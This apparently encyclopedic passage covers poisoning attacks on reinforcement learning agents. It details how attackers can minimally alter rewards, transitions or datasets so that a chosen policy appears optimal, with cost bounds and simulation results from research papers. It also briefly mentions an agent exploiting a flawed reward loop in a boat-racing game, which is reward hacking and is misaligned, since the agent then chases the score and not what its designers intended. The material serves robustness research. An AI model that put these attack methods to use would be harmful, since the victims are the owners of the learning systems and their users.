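# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to poisoned or adversarial environment dynamics

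## Learning agents, environments and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from the consequences of its own actions. The agent chooses an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent comes to prefer the actions that brought more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning for driving, healthcare, recommender systems and tuning models on human feedback. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives these uses as the reason to worry about its security.

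A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the rewards and state changes it observes, so anyone who can alter either can shape what it learns. Researchers call this environment poisoning. An agent is robust to the extent that it still performs well when someone has tampered with its environment. Most of the difficulty lies in defining "performs well" and deciding how much tampering to allow for.

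### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The model usually also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, γ can be 1.

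For example, a delivery robot might make the same trip every day by either a road or a bridge. The safe road always gives a reward of 0.5. The bridge gives 1 if it is open, which has a true probability of 0.8, and 0 if it is closed. As an MDP, this has a starting state (the fork), two actions, and a few end states.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it from that state onward. At the fork, "Always take the road" has value 0.5, "Always take the bridge" has value 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and tossing a coin between the two has value 0.65. "Always take the bridge" is the optimal policy, although the robot gets no reward one day in five.

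With two actions and one decision, anyone can list the policies and compare them. In a task with many states that is hopeless, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The Bellman equation gets round this by defining the best achievable value of a state, V⋆(s), through the values of the states that can follow it:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

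The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In the two-route example, if "bridge open" and "bridge closed" are next states worth 1 and 0, and γ = 1, the bracket is 0.8 for the bridge and 0.5 for the road, so V⋆ at the fork is 0.8.

The equation also shows where an attacker can interfere. Both R and P appear inside the bracket, and a large enough change to either can reverse the order of two actions. The attacker can make this change at a state other than the one where the agent is choosing. Since V⋆(s′) is given by the same equation one step later, the effect of tampering with a distant state propagates back to every earlier decision that might lead there.

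### Planning, learning online and learning from records

An agent that has the full model, including R and P, can compute its policy without acting, which is called planning. A common method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a tenth of its starting size within 22 sweeps.

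Usually an agent can't be given a correct model, so an online learner has to learn by acting. Unlike a planner, the robot must sometimes take the bridge to learn its value. After 10 crossings, its estimate of that value is typically off by nearly 0.13, and a run of bad luck can make a sensible learner choose the road for a while. After 100 crossings, the typical error is about 0.04, which is small compared with the gap of 0.3 between the routes.

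An offline learner gets a fixed dataset, with rows of state, action, reward and next state that an earlier policy produced. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) attributes the difficulty of this setting to the agent's inability to gather new data to correct its mistakes. This limitation matters even more for security, because the learner cannot collect experience that might contradict a forged row.

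The word "offline" causes some confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) uses it for an agent that plans. The attacker rewrites the MDP once, and the agent then computes the best policy for the rewritten version. Elsewhere the word nearly always means learning from a fixed dataset. The two settings are closely related, since one way to learn from a dataset is to estimate an MDP from it and plan in the estimate. However, an attacker in the dataset setting edits rows of the dataset instead of the MDP's transition probabilities.

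Online learners need a measure of how much their learning costs, and the usual one is regret: the reward lost, summed over time, compared with a stated benchmark policy. For a task that comes in episodes, such as one trip per day, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) gives the common form:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V⋆ − V(πₖ) ]

Here K is the number of episodes and V(πₖ) is the value of the policy the agent used in episode k. Each day on the road adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to the regret. A day on the bridge adds nothing, even if the bridge is closed that day, because this form of regret compares expected values rather than actual rewards.

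A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per episode goes to zero. Its total regret can keep growing forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K. Suppose the robot takes the road on about √K of its first K trips. After 10,000 trips it has taken the road 100 times, for a total regret of 30, or 0.003 per trip. After a million trips the total regret is 300, or 0.0003 per trip.

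### What an attacker may vary

Most early work on poisoning dealt only with rewards, which attackers can tamper with wherever the public supplies them. The usual example is a news recommender, where the state is the system's information about a reader, the action is the article it shows, and the reward is a click. Anyone who can produce clicks, with a bot or just a misleading headline, can alter the rewards.

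Rakhsha and colleagues point out that for some systems the transitions are the more natural target. One of their examples is inventory management, where the state is the stock in hand, the action is how much to order, and market supply and demand determine the next state. A rival who buys a product in bulk or holds back deliveries alters the transitions without tampering with the firm's accounts. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, study a more physical version, in which the attacker adjusts quantities such as gravity or surface friction to change how the environment responds to every action. Attacks that distort the agent's observations, or replace its actions before they take effect, are a separate line of research.

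Attacks also differ in when they happen. An attack during training changes the policy the agent learns, while an attack at deployment leaves the policy alone and changes the conditions it runs in, so that a robot trained on one bridge meets a different one. Backdoors involve both stages, because the agent learns a hidden behaviour in training that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Timing within training matters too. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an adversary who must decide on the corruption before seeing the learner's policy for the episode from one who can see the policy first. The second is stronger because it can save its corruption for episodes in which the policy sends the robot towards the bridge.

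Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. The usual labels, "white-box" for full knowledge and "black-box" for little, are ambiguous unless a paper specifies whether they refer to the environment or the agent. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the environment's true rewards and transitions, but knows only that the agent learns reasonably well, not which algorithm it uses. Xu and colleagues object that outsiders seldom understand real environments this well. Their attacker starts with no model of the environment or the learner and relies on the agent's recorded behaviour and the physical settings it can adjust. Results for this attacker are better evidence of what an outsider could do in the near future, while Rakhsha and colleagues' results show what is possible with fuller knowledge of the environment.

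Lastly, there is the budget. With no limit on tampering nothing could be robust, so every guarantee fixes a measure of how much the attacker changes, and the measures do not all count the same thing. For reward attacks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the gap between the true and the altered reward at every step that the agent actually takes:

C = Σ | true reward − altered reward |

Chen and colleagues keep separate totals for rewards and transitions. At each step they count the largest change anywhere in the task, including changes to actions the agent did not choose. If someone alters the bridge's payment on a day when the robot takes the road, this measure counts the full change, whereas one limited to chosen actions counts nothing. Earlier work counted only the number of corrupted episodes, so a slightly altered episode counted as much as one altered throughout. Changes to transitions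 are usually measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Moving a probability of 0.1 from "open" to "closed" therefore counts as 0.2, because one outcome loses 0.1 and the other gains it. The guarantees for learners under attack get weaker as this total, called the corruption budget, grows.

### Falsified feedback and a changed world

Two attacks can agree on all these points and still call for opposite judgements of the agent. Suppose the robot crosses the open bridge and delivers its parcel, and the owner is paid, but somebody edits the log to show a payment of 0. Only the agent's information is wrong. If somebody instead closes the bridge day after day, the log also shows 0, but it is correct because the owner receives no payment.

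In the setting of *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), nature draws a true loss each round, an adversary produces a corrupted copy, and the learner suffers the true loss but sees only the copy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the same distinction within the MDP, which has both a true reward and an observed reward. In one of its examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game finds a loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. A badly designed scoring rule is enough to cause this mismatch, even without an attacker. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built test environments around such mismatches by grading agents on a performance function that the agents never see.

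The second case is the natural one when the transitions change in a running system. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. When an attacker misroutes a packet there, the packet actually goes the wrong way, so a routing policy should be judged by its performance on the attacked network, even if it would have been excellent on the healthy one.

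The right benchmark depends on whether the attacker falsified the feedback or changed the environment itself. If the feedback is false, the agent should be judged on the reward it earned in the clean environment, because that is where its actions took effect. If the environment has changed, the agent really did receive the altered rewards, so it should be compared with the best policy for the altered environment. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) makes this distinction for the simpler problem of choosing repeatedly among a fixed set of options. It shows that the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, where C is the total amount of corruption. With C = 50 over 10,000 rounds, the difference is at most 0.01 per round, and the choice of benchmark hardly matters. If C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the two benchmarks can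 give very different results.

Regret in MDPs can be measured in either the clean MDP or the corrupted ones, so a reader comparing two bounds has to check which convention each uses. Chen and colleagues measure it only in the clean MDP, while Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure it in the corrupted ones. Because the corrupted environment may change from one episode to the next, their benchmark is the fixed policy that would have done best over the whole sequence.

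The distinction between falsified data and a changed environment is harder to draw for transitions than for rewards. An attacker can falsify transitions in a planner's model or a stored dataset without changing the real environment. But Rakhsha and colleagues describe an attack on online learners that draws the next state from altered probabilities. The agent actually moves to that state, so its environment has changed for the duration of training. If that training happens in a simulator and the agent is then deployed on the unaltered task, it should still be scored on that task, because the simulator's rewards have no value in themselves. The benchmark should be the environment where the agent earns the rewards its owner cares about, which may not be the one where it learned.

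The agent may be unable to tell whether its environment has changed or its records have been forged. Suppose the robot's records show the bridge open on fewer than half of all days. Accurate records of a bridge that has got worse can be identical to forged records of a good one, and no learning rule that sees only the records can respond to them differently. A competent learner therefore settles on the road in both cases. This is the right choice if the bridge has got worse, but if the records are forged, the robot loses 0.3 in reward per trip, or 300 over a thousand trips. A no-regret guarantee does not prevent this loss, because it applies to the environment that the feedback describes, and a robot that learns better from forged records avoids the bridge more reliably.

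## How an attacker makes a chosen policy look optimal

To keep the delivery robot off the bridge, an attacker has to alter whatever the robot learns from so that the road looks better than the bridge. Many alterations would do this, but an attacker who wants to limit their effort and avoid detection looks for the smallest one. Finding it is an optimisation problem, which a standard solver can solve in about a second for some kinds of attack on small tasks.

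### Rewriting the rewards in a dataset

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma et al., 2019) poses the problem for an offline learner. The learner estimates R by averaging the rewards in its dataset and P by counting the recorded transitions, then plans in the estimated MDP. The attacker knows this procedure, has the dataset, and may overwrite any reward in it, but does not change the states or actions.

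The attacker starts from a target policy, written π†, which is the behaviour the learner should end up with. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following π† from then on. The attacker needs rewards for which

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

in every state s and for every action a other than the target action π†(s). The number ε is the margin. Without it the target action could tie with another, and the learner might pick the wrong one. Among all the rewards that meet this condition, the attacker wants those closest to the originals. This is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false minima where a solver could get stuck.

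The problem has a solution for every target policy, however bad. With P fixed, each table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the attacker can choose a table that favours the target policy and compute the rewards that produce it.

Suppose the robot learns from records of 100 bridge crossings, 80 of them successful, and 10 road trips. To make the road look better by a margin of 0.1, the attacker could turn 40 of the successes into failures, which lowers the bridge's apparent value to 0.4 and changes the rewards by 40 in total. Raising the reward of all 10 road trips by 0.4 achieves the same margin with a total change of only 4, because the road then looks worth 0.9. Falsifying an action's value takes less total change when the dataset has few records of that action. Ma and colleagues' lower bound on the total change therefore grows with the number of records for the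 least-recorded action.

In their experiments, the attacks were small relative to the original rewards, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. In one grid world, a change of 2.64 to rewards measuring 21.61 diverted the agent onto a route of the attacker's choosing. In another, a change of 0.38 to rewards measuring 11.09 sent the agent to a more distant goal. They also attacked a simulated vehicle that learned from 400 rows of data to drive to a fixed point. A change of 0.73 to rewards measuring 112.94 made it learn to drive to a point one unit away. The typical change was about 0.04 per row, in rewards whose typical size was about 5.6. With the vehicle's controller, the attacker can only choose target policies that would be optimal for some loss function of the form the controller assumes.

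Reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning, changes the rewards without changing which policy is optimal. In a two-state task where staying put is best, Ma and colleagues found that shaping did not affect the learner's choice, but their attack made the learner move instead by swapping the rewards for staying and moving.

### Changing transitions as well

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to transitions. The conference paper treats attacks on rewards and attacks on transitions separately, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. The longer journal version lets the attacker change both at once and also covers agents that discount later rewards.

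Both versions give each policy a score, which is its average reward per step:

ρ(π) = Σ μ(s) R(s, π(s))

Here μ(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s. With discounting, earlier steps count for more in that share. The attack succeeds if, in the poisoned environment, the target policy beats every other policy by the margin:

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every π other than π†

The cost of the attack combines the changes to rewards and transitions. Writing R̂ and P̂ for the poisoned versions,

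Cost = ( Σ [ wᵣ · |R̂ − R| + wₜ · Σ |P̂ − P| ]ᵖ )^(1/p)

The outer sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action, and the inner one over the possible next states. The weights wᵣ and wₜ set how heavily changes to rewards and transitions count. If wₜ is very large, the attacker will change only rewards. When the exponent p is 1, the formula gives the total of the changes, and as p grows, the result approaches the largest single change. Rakhsha and colleagues use the largest change for attacks on a planner and the total for attacks on an online learner, where the attacker's changes are counted at every step.

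In the two-route example, treat each trip as one step, so that the road scores 0.5 and the bridge 0.8. With a margin of 0.1 and the road left alone, the bridge must appear to score 0.4. The attacker can cut the reward for choosing the bridge by 0.4, which is a weighted change of 0.4 if both weights are 1. Alternatively, the attacker can lower the probability that the bridge is open from 0.8 to 0.4. This is a weighted change of 0.8, because the probability that the bridge is closed also rises by 0.4.

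The attacker's best choice depends on how reward and probability changes are weighted. In their joint simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues set wᵣ = 3 and wₜ = 1. With those weights, the reward cut would have a weighted size of 1.2 and the change in probability would still have one of 0.8, so the attacker should change the probability.

Transition poisoning can also fail altogether. If a failed crossing gave a reward of 0.45 instead of 0, the bridge would be worth at least 0.45 whatever its probability of being open, and the attacker could never make it appear worth only 0.4. Reward attacks have no such floor, so an attacker who can change rewards can always succeed.

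### Checking only the neighbouring policies

The condition for success compares the target policy with each of the |A|^|S| − 1 alternatives, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. A task with 100 states and two actions has more than 10³⁰ alternatives.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to make the target policy beat its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. If the target policy beats each neighbour by at least ε, it beats every other policy by at least ε. There are only |S||A| − |S| neighbours, or 100 in the same task.

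The proof changes a distant policy to match the target policy one state at a time. If the target beats all of its neighbours (the policies that differ from it in one state), then the target action has the highest Q-value in every state, which makes the target the only optimal policy. A policy that differs from the target in three states is therefore worse than the target, so switching to the target action must help in at least one of those states. After that switch, the policy differs in two states and its score has not fallen. Another such switch turns it into a neighbour. The original policy therefore scores no higher than some neighbour, and since every neighbour scores at least ε below the target, the original policy does too.

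This argument holds only if every policy visits every state. Otherwise, a policy could tie with the target by differing from it only in states the policy never visits. To ensure that every state is still visited, Rakhsha and colleagues do not let the attacker reduce any transition probability below a fixed fraction δ of its original value. In their simulations δ is 0.0001, so the restriction is slight.

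### Which attacks are easy to compute

The constraints are few, but they are simple only when the attacker changes rewards alone. A policy's score depends on the share of time it spends in each state, and these shares depend on the transitions. An attacker who changes only rewards knows the shares in advance, so each constraint is linear in the unknown rewards and the problem is convex. An attacker who changes transitions has to find the shares and the transition probabilities together, so the constraints contain products of unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. This holds for attacks on transitions alone and for unrestricted attacks on both rewards and transitions.

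The joint problem becomes convex again if the attacker leaves the target actions untouched, so that an agent following the target policy sees only genuine rewards and transitions. The attacker can then compute the target policy's score and state values beforehand, along with the expected travel time T(s′, s) from any state s′ to any state s. The only awkward quantity left is the share of time a neighbour spends in the state s where it deviates. That share is one divided by the average time it takes to return to s. For an agent that maximises average reward, the return time is

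1 + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) T(s′, s)

This is linear in the altered probabilities, and a similar formula holds with discounting. The problem splits into |S|(|A| − 1) separate smaller problems, one for each pair of a state and a non-target action.

Where the problem is not convex, Rakhsha and colleagues settle for an approximate answer. They randomly alter the transitions of the target actions in ways that raise the target policy's score, solve the convex problem from each of these starting points, and keep the cheapest result. The journal version compares how long the four kinds of attack took to compute on a chain of states with two actions, averaged over five runs:

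| Attack | Problem | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Convex | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, target actions untouched | Convex | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only | Not convex | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions, no restriction | Not convex | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |

Even the slowest of these took under five minutes, so computing time is no obstacle to an attacker at this scale. However, all of these tasks have few enough states to list in a table, and Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous environments to future work.

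### How much an attack must cost

An attacker who has not yet solved the problem can still put limits on the price. The key quantity is the gap that the attack must close for each non-target action:

χ(s, a) = [ ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε ] / μ(s)

The numerator is the amount by which the neighbour's score has to fall. If it is negative, the target already wins by more than the margin and χ is 0. The denominator μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in state s, where it takes the different action a. If that share is a tenth, each unit cut from the reward there lowers the neighbour's score by only 0.1, so the attacker must cut the reward by 0.5 to lower the score by 0.05. In the two-route example, every trip starts at the fork, so μ is 1 and χ is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

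For attacks on rewards alone, with wᵣ = 1, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cheapest attack satisfies

(α/2) · max χ ≤ Cost ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ

where ‖χ‖ₚ adds up the gaps in the same way as the cost formula. The upper bound comes from an explicit attack that reduces the reward of every non-target action by exactly its gap. The lower bound holds for any attack. It contains a factor of one half because the attacker can also raise the rewards of the target actions. In the two-route example, raising the road's reward by 0.2 and cutting the bridge's by 0.2 gives a margin of 0.1. If only the largest single change counts, this costs 0.2 instead of 0.4.

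α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. When α is small, different actions can lead to very different futures, and a small change to the reward at each step can add up to a large change in value. In the chain used in the simulations, α is 0.1. If the attack's size is measured by its largest single change, the upper bound for this chain is 20 times the lower bound.

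Transition attacks send the agent to worse states after it takes a non-target action. They therefore require large changes to the transitions when all states have similar values, and may be impossible when rewards are nearly constant. An attack exists if the target action would be ahead by at least ε(1 + D) when the attacker sends the agent to the worst state almost every time it takes the non-target action. This must hold for every state and non-target action where the target action doesn't already win by the required margin. D is the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy.

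When the attacker may change both, Rakhsha and colleagues obtain the upper bound by choosing the cheaper method for each action. Cutting a reward by 1 costs wᵣ and lowers the action's value by 1. Moving one unit of probability from a good next state to the worst one costs 2wₜ and lowers the action's value by γ times the difference between the two states. Changing transitions is the better buy if

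γ · wᵣ · (V(good state) − V(worst state)) > 2wₜ

The attack shifts probability while this holds, starting with the best next states and stopping before it overshoots the gap. It closes the rest of the gap by cutting the reward, which gives

Cost ≤ ‖ wₜ · G + wᵣ · (χ′ − F) ‖ₚ

Here G is the total change in probability for each action, and F is the value the action loses as a result. χ′ is the gap computed with a somewhat larger margin, because altered transitions also alter how often the agent visits each state. The matching lower bound is

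Cost ≥ (1 − γ + γδα) / (2/wᵣ + γ·sp(V)/wₜ) · max χ₀

where sp(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest state values under the target policy, and χ₀ is the gap with no margin. The denominator measures how much value the attacker can shift per unit of cost, so the bound rises when rewards and transitions are expensive to change and falls when some states are much worse than others.

These joint bounds are too far apart to predict the cost of an attack. For one version of the four-state chain with γ = 0.99, the lower bound was 0.006 and the upper bound was 9.851, while the solver found an attack with a cost of 0.831. The bounds are more useful for showing what makes a task's attack cost high.

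### Simulated attacks on a planner

The chain in these simulations has four states, and the agent can move left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. The target policy is to move right in every state. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, and Rakhsha and colleagues varied the reward in the fourth from −5 to 5. They repeated the tests on a navigation task with nine states and two actions in each.

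On both tasks, the attacks that could change rewards always succeeded, but they needed larger changes as the margin rose. Attacks on transitions alone failed on the chain when the margin exceeded 0.75. In the conference paper, where the agent maximises average reward, the limit was 0.85. The solver for these attacks is approximate, so a better one might succeed at slightly larger margins.

Poisoning rewards and transitions together could require much smaller changes than poisoning either alone. The joint attack also required much smaller changes when it was free to tamper with the target actions than when it left them untouched. An attacker who poisons an MDP once, before the agent plans in it, therefore has good reason to tamper with the target actions too, but doing so is a mistake against an agent that learns as it acts.

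### Steering an agent while it learns

An online learner receives rewards and next states one step at a time, so the attacker computes the poisoned MDP in advance and draws each reward and next state from it. The learner runs its usual algorithm and gradually settles on the optimal policy for the poisoned MDP, which is the target policy.

In the poisoned two-route task, the road pays 0.5 and the bridge appears to pay 0.4. Every crossing therefore adds 0.1 to the robot's regret, measured in the poisoned environment. If that regret is 100 over 10,000 trips, the robot crosses the bridge at most 1,000 times. Rakhsha and colleagues prove the general version for agents that maximise average reward:

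expected deviations ≤ (μₘₐₓ / ε) · (expected regret + 2 · max |V|)

A deviation is a step on which the agent does not take the target action. The factor μₘₐₓ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, so it is at most 1. The term with V accounts for some states being better places to start or finish than others. The robot starts every trip at the fork, so neither μₘₐₓ nor the V term matters, and the bound reduces to regret divided by margin. For agents that discount future rewards, the journal version replaces the bound with a count of the steps on which the agent acts worse than any near-optimal policy would.

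If the attacker leaves the road untouched, only the crossings add to the attack's cost. A thousand crossings at 0.4 each total 400, or an average of 0.04 per trip. Poisoning the transitions instead would cost up to 800. The robot takes the road at least 9,000 times. If the attacker has falsified only the rewards, the robot loses 0.3 of real reward on each of those trips, or at least 2,700 in total, for an attack cost of at most 400.

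The attack that splits the change between the two routes does badly here, although it looked better against a planner, where it needed a change of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Because it also alters the reward for the road, the attacker has to change the reward by 0.2 on every trip, even when the robot behaves as intended. Over 10,000 trips the changes add up to 2,000, and the change per trip never falls.

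An attacker needs to tamper less when the learner is better. Suppose the robot's regret grows as the square root of the number of trips, reaching 100 after 10,000 trips and 1,000 after a million. After a million trips, the robot has crossed the bridge at most 10,000 times, and the attacker's average tampering per trip has fallen from 0.04 to 0.004.

A wider margin always requires a larger total change to the rewards when the victim is a planner. With an online learner, a wider margin requires a larger change at each deviation but also makes deviations rarer. With a margin of 0.3, the bridge's reward must appear to be 0.2, so the attacker must change it by 0.6 on each crossing. The same regret of 100 now allows only 333 crossings, and the total change is at most 200 instead of 400. With a margin of 0.01, a regret of 100 would allow the robot to cross on all 10,000 trips, so the attacker would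 have no guarantee.

Earlier evidence for this came from bandits, which are tasks like the robot's, with a single repeated choice and no change of state. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) reports a simulation of a learner that mostly picks whichever of two options looks best. The learner chose the worse option in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 under attack. The paper also tested the UCB algorithm, which picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Most of the total change to UCB's rewards came near the beginning, because a few large early changes lower the better option's average and the learner then seldom returns to it.

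In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) found an attack on UCB whose total cost grows only as √log T over T rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises √log T by less than a quarter. This attack targets one known algorithm, whereas the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues works on any learner with low regret, so their costs are not directly comparable.

Rakhsha and colleagues' online attack requires the attacker to intervene every time the agent deviates from the chosen policy, and to know the true rewards and transitions in order to compute the poisoned ones. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) presents an attack that doesn't require knowing the dynamics. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack also requires that the agent trust all its feedback, and that the attacker be able to change one action's rewards or transitions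 without affecting those of other actions. That may not be possible when actions share features. For such tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues provide a test of whether a reward attack can succeed with little poisoning.

In the journal version, Rakhsha and colleagues simulated the online attack on the same two tasks, with a margin of 0.1 and 20 runs per setting. Each run lasted 100,000 steps on the chain and 500,000 on the navigation task. One learner used UCRL, a no-regret algorithm for average reward. The other used Q-learning, which estimates action values directly, and chose a random action with a constant probability of 0.001.

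When the attack left the target actions untouched, both learners came to follow the target policy at a low average cost to the attacker. The unrestricted attack had a lower cost against the planner, but against the learners its cost grew in proportion to time. Under the restricted attack, the rate of deviations and the attacker's average cost both kept falling with UCRL but levelled off with Q-learning. Q-learning's constant exploration makes it try non-target actions forever, and each one adds to the attacker's cost.

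## Which tasks can be attacked cheaply and which cannot

An attacker who can set each action's reward separately to any value can make any policy look optimal. Real attackers often have less freedom. A star rating has a minimum and maximum, a system may reject rewards that look implausible, and a learner that generalises will apply what it learns about one action to others. Under such limits, some tasks are hard or impossible to poison even if the agent runs a standard algorithm with no defences.

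### A cap on each change

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change the reward by at most Δ at every step, indefinitely. The victim uses Q-learning with occasional random actions, and the attacker knows the environment and can see the victim's current value estimates.

If every reward rises by Δ, every value rises by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, no attack can push the estimates further than this from the true values. At best, then, the attacker raises the target action by Δ/(1 − γ) and lowers the best action by the same amount. Let g be the largest gap between the best action and the target action in any state. The attack is impossible if

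Δ < (1 − γ) · g / 2

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an attack that succeeds whenever

Δ > (1 + γ) · g / 2

The attack raises the value of each target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers the others by the same amount. Each altered reward has to produce this shift and offset the shift in the next state's value, which together require changing the reward by at most Δ.

In the two-route example, g is 0.3 and γ can be 0 because each trip is a single decision, so both thresholds are 0.15. An attacker will succeed if it can add slightly more than 0.15 to the road's reward and subtract the same amount from the bridge's, and will fail if its cap is below 0.15. In longer tasks, the two thresholds differ. With γ = 0.9, the upper one is 19 times the lower one, and neither result covers the range between them.

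A third threshold replaces g with the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times that gap, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely. This helps only if the attacker's cap does not grow with the rewards.

One test of the thresholds used a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall whenever it was at the left-hand end. The lower threshold was 0.0069 and the upper threshold was 0.132. With a cap of 0.2, the agent's estimates were inconsistent with the target policy on about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. Attacks also succeeded with a cap of 0.1, so exceeding the upper threshold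 is sufficient but not necessary for an attack to succeed.

That attack is slow because it always makes the same change for a given state and action. The agent has to reach each target state through its own random exploration, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker instead bases each change on the agent's current estimates. Zhang and colleagues' version starts with the target state farthest from the starting point. It temporarily rewards moves that lead there, teaches the agent the target action, and then moves on to the next state without undoing what the agent has learned.

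With a cap of 1, this attack needed about 30 steps on the five-state chain, and a version improved with reinforcement learning needed 13. On chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps grew linearly for adaptive attacks and exponentially for fixed ones. But adaptive attacks need large changes to be faster, and with a cap of 0.1 they were no faster than fixed ones. The proof that adaptive attacks are fast also requires that the attacker care about only a few states, at most roughly the logarithm of the total number.

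### Rewards confined to a fixed range

These step counts measure how soon an attack works, not how much it changes the rewards. The total change is considered small if it is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. To keep it sublinear, the attacker must not interfere with the target actions, as in the earlier attacks on online learners.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where no such attack exists if rewards must be between 0 and 1. The task has two states, A and B, and lasts two steps. The agent can stay or switch in either state. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and switching always gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to always stay.

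An agent that starts in A and stays twice earns 0.5. If it switches to B and stays there, the attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0 but cannot change the 0.6 for staying in B, because staying is a target action. Switching therefore earns at least 0.6, more than staying in A, so the attack fails. The transition attack failed in a similar way when a closed bridge still yielded 0.45. With no lower limit on rewards, the attacker could report −0.2 for switching, and the total would fall to 0.4. The attacker could also raise the reward for staying in A, but would then have to alter rewards in every episode.

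Replacing the agent's actions is not enough either. If the attacker turns every switch into a stay, the agent gets 0.5 whichever action it chooses, so it has no reason to prefer staying. Combining the two methods works. Whenever the agent deviates from the target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. An agent that tries to switch in A therefore stays in A and sees 0 followed by at most 0.25.

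Rangi and colleagues proved that this combined attack succeeds whenever the average rewards are positive and the learner's regret grows as √T over T episodes. The total corruption it requires also grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. An attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than √T cannot work on every such learner, because Chen and colleagues' robust learner withstands it.

### Actions that share features

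So far, the attacker has been able to change one action's reward without affecting the agent's estimate for any other. This stops being true when the agent generalises. The simplest model of a task with generalisation is the linear MDP, which describes each state-action pair by a list of d numbers called features, φ(s, a). The rewards and transitions are weighted sums of these features:

R(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

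P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) Pᵢ(s′)

The learner knows the features but has to learn the weights θ and the distributions Pᵢ, which can differ from step to step. The tabular setting is the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature.

In a linear MDP, the value of an action is also a weighted sum of its features. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this to build LSVI-UCB, a learner that fits the weights to all its past data by least squares and adds a bonus to actions whose features it has seldom seen. Its regret depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. If the task is only approximately linear, the regret bound gains a term proportional to the number of steps.

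Suppose the delivery robot describes each route by one feature, such as the time it saves, which is 0.5 for the road and 0.8 for the bridge. It learns a single weight, whose true value is 1. Any positive weight makes the bridge look better, so the attacker has to make the learned weight negative to get the robot to prefer the road. But every road trip with an unaltered reward of 0.5 is evidence that the weight is 1.

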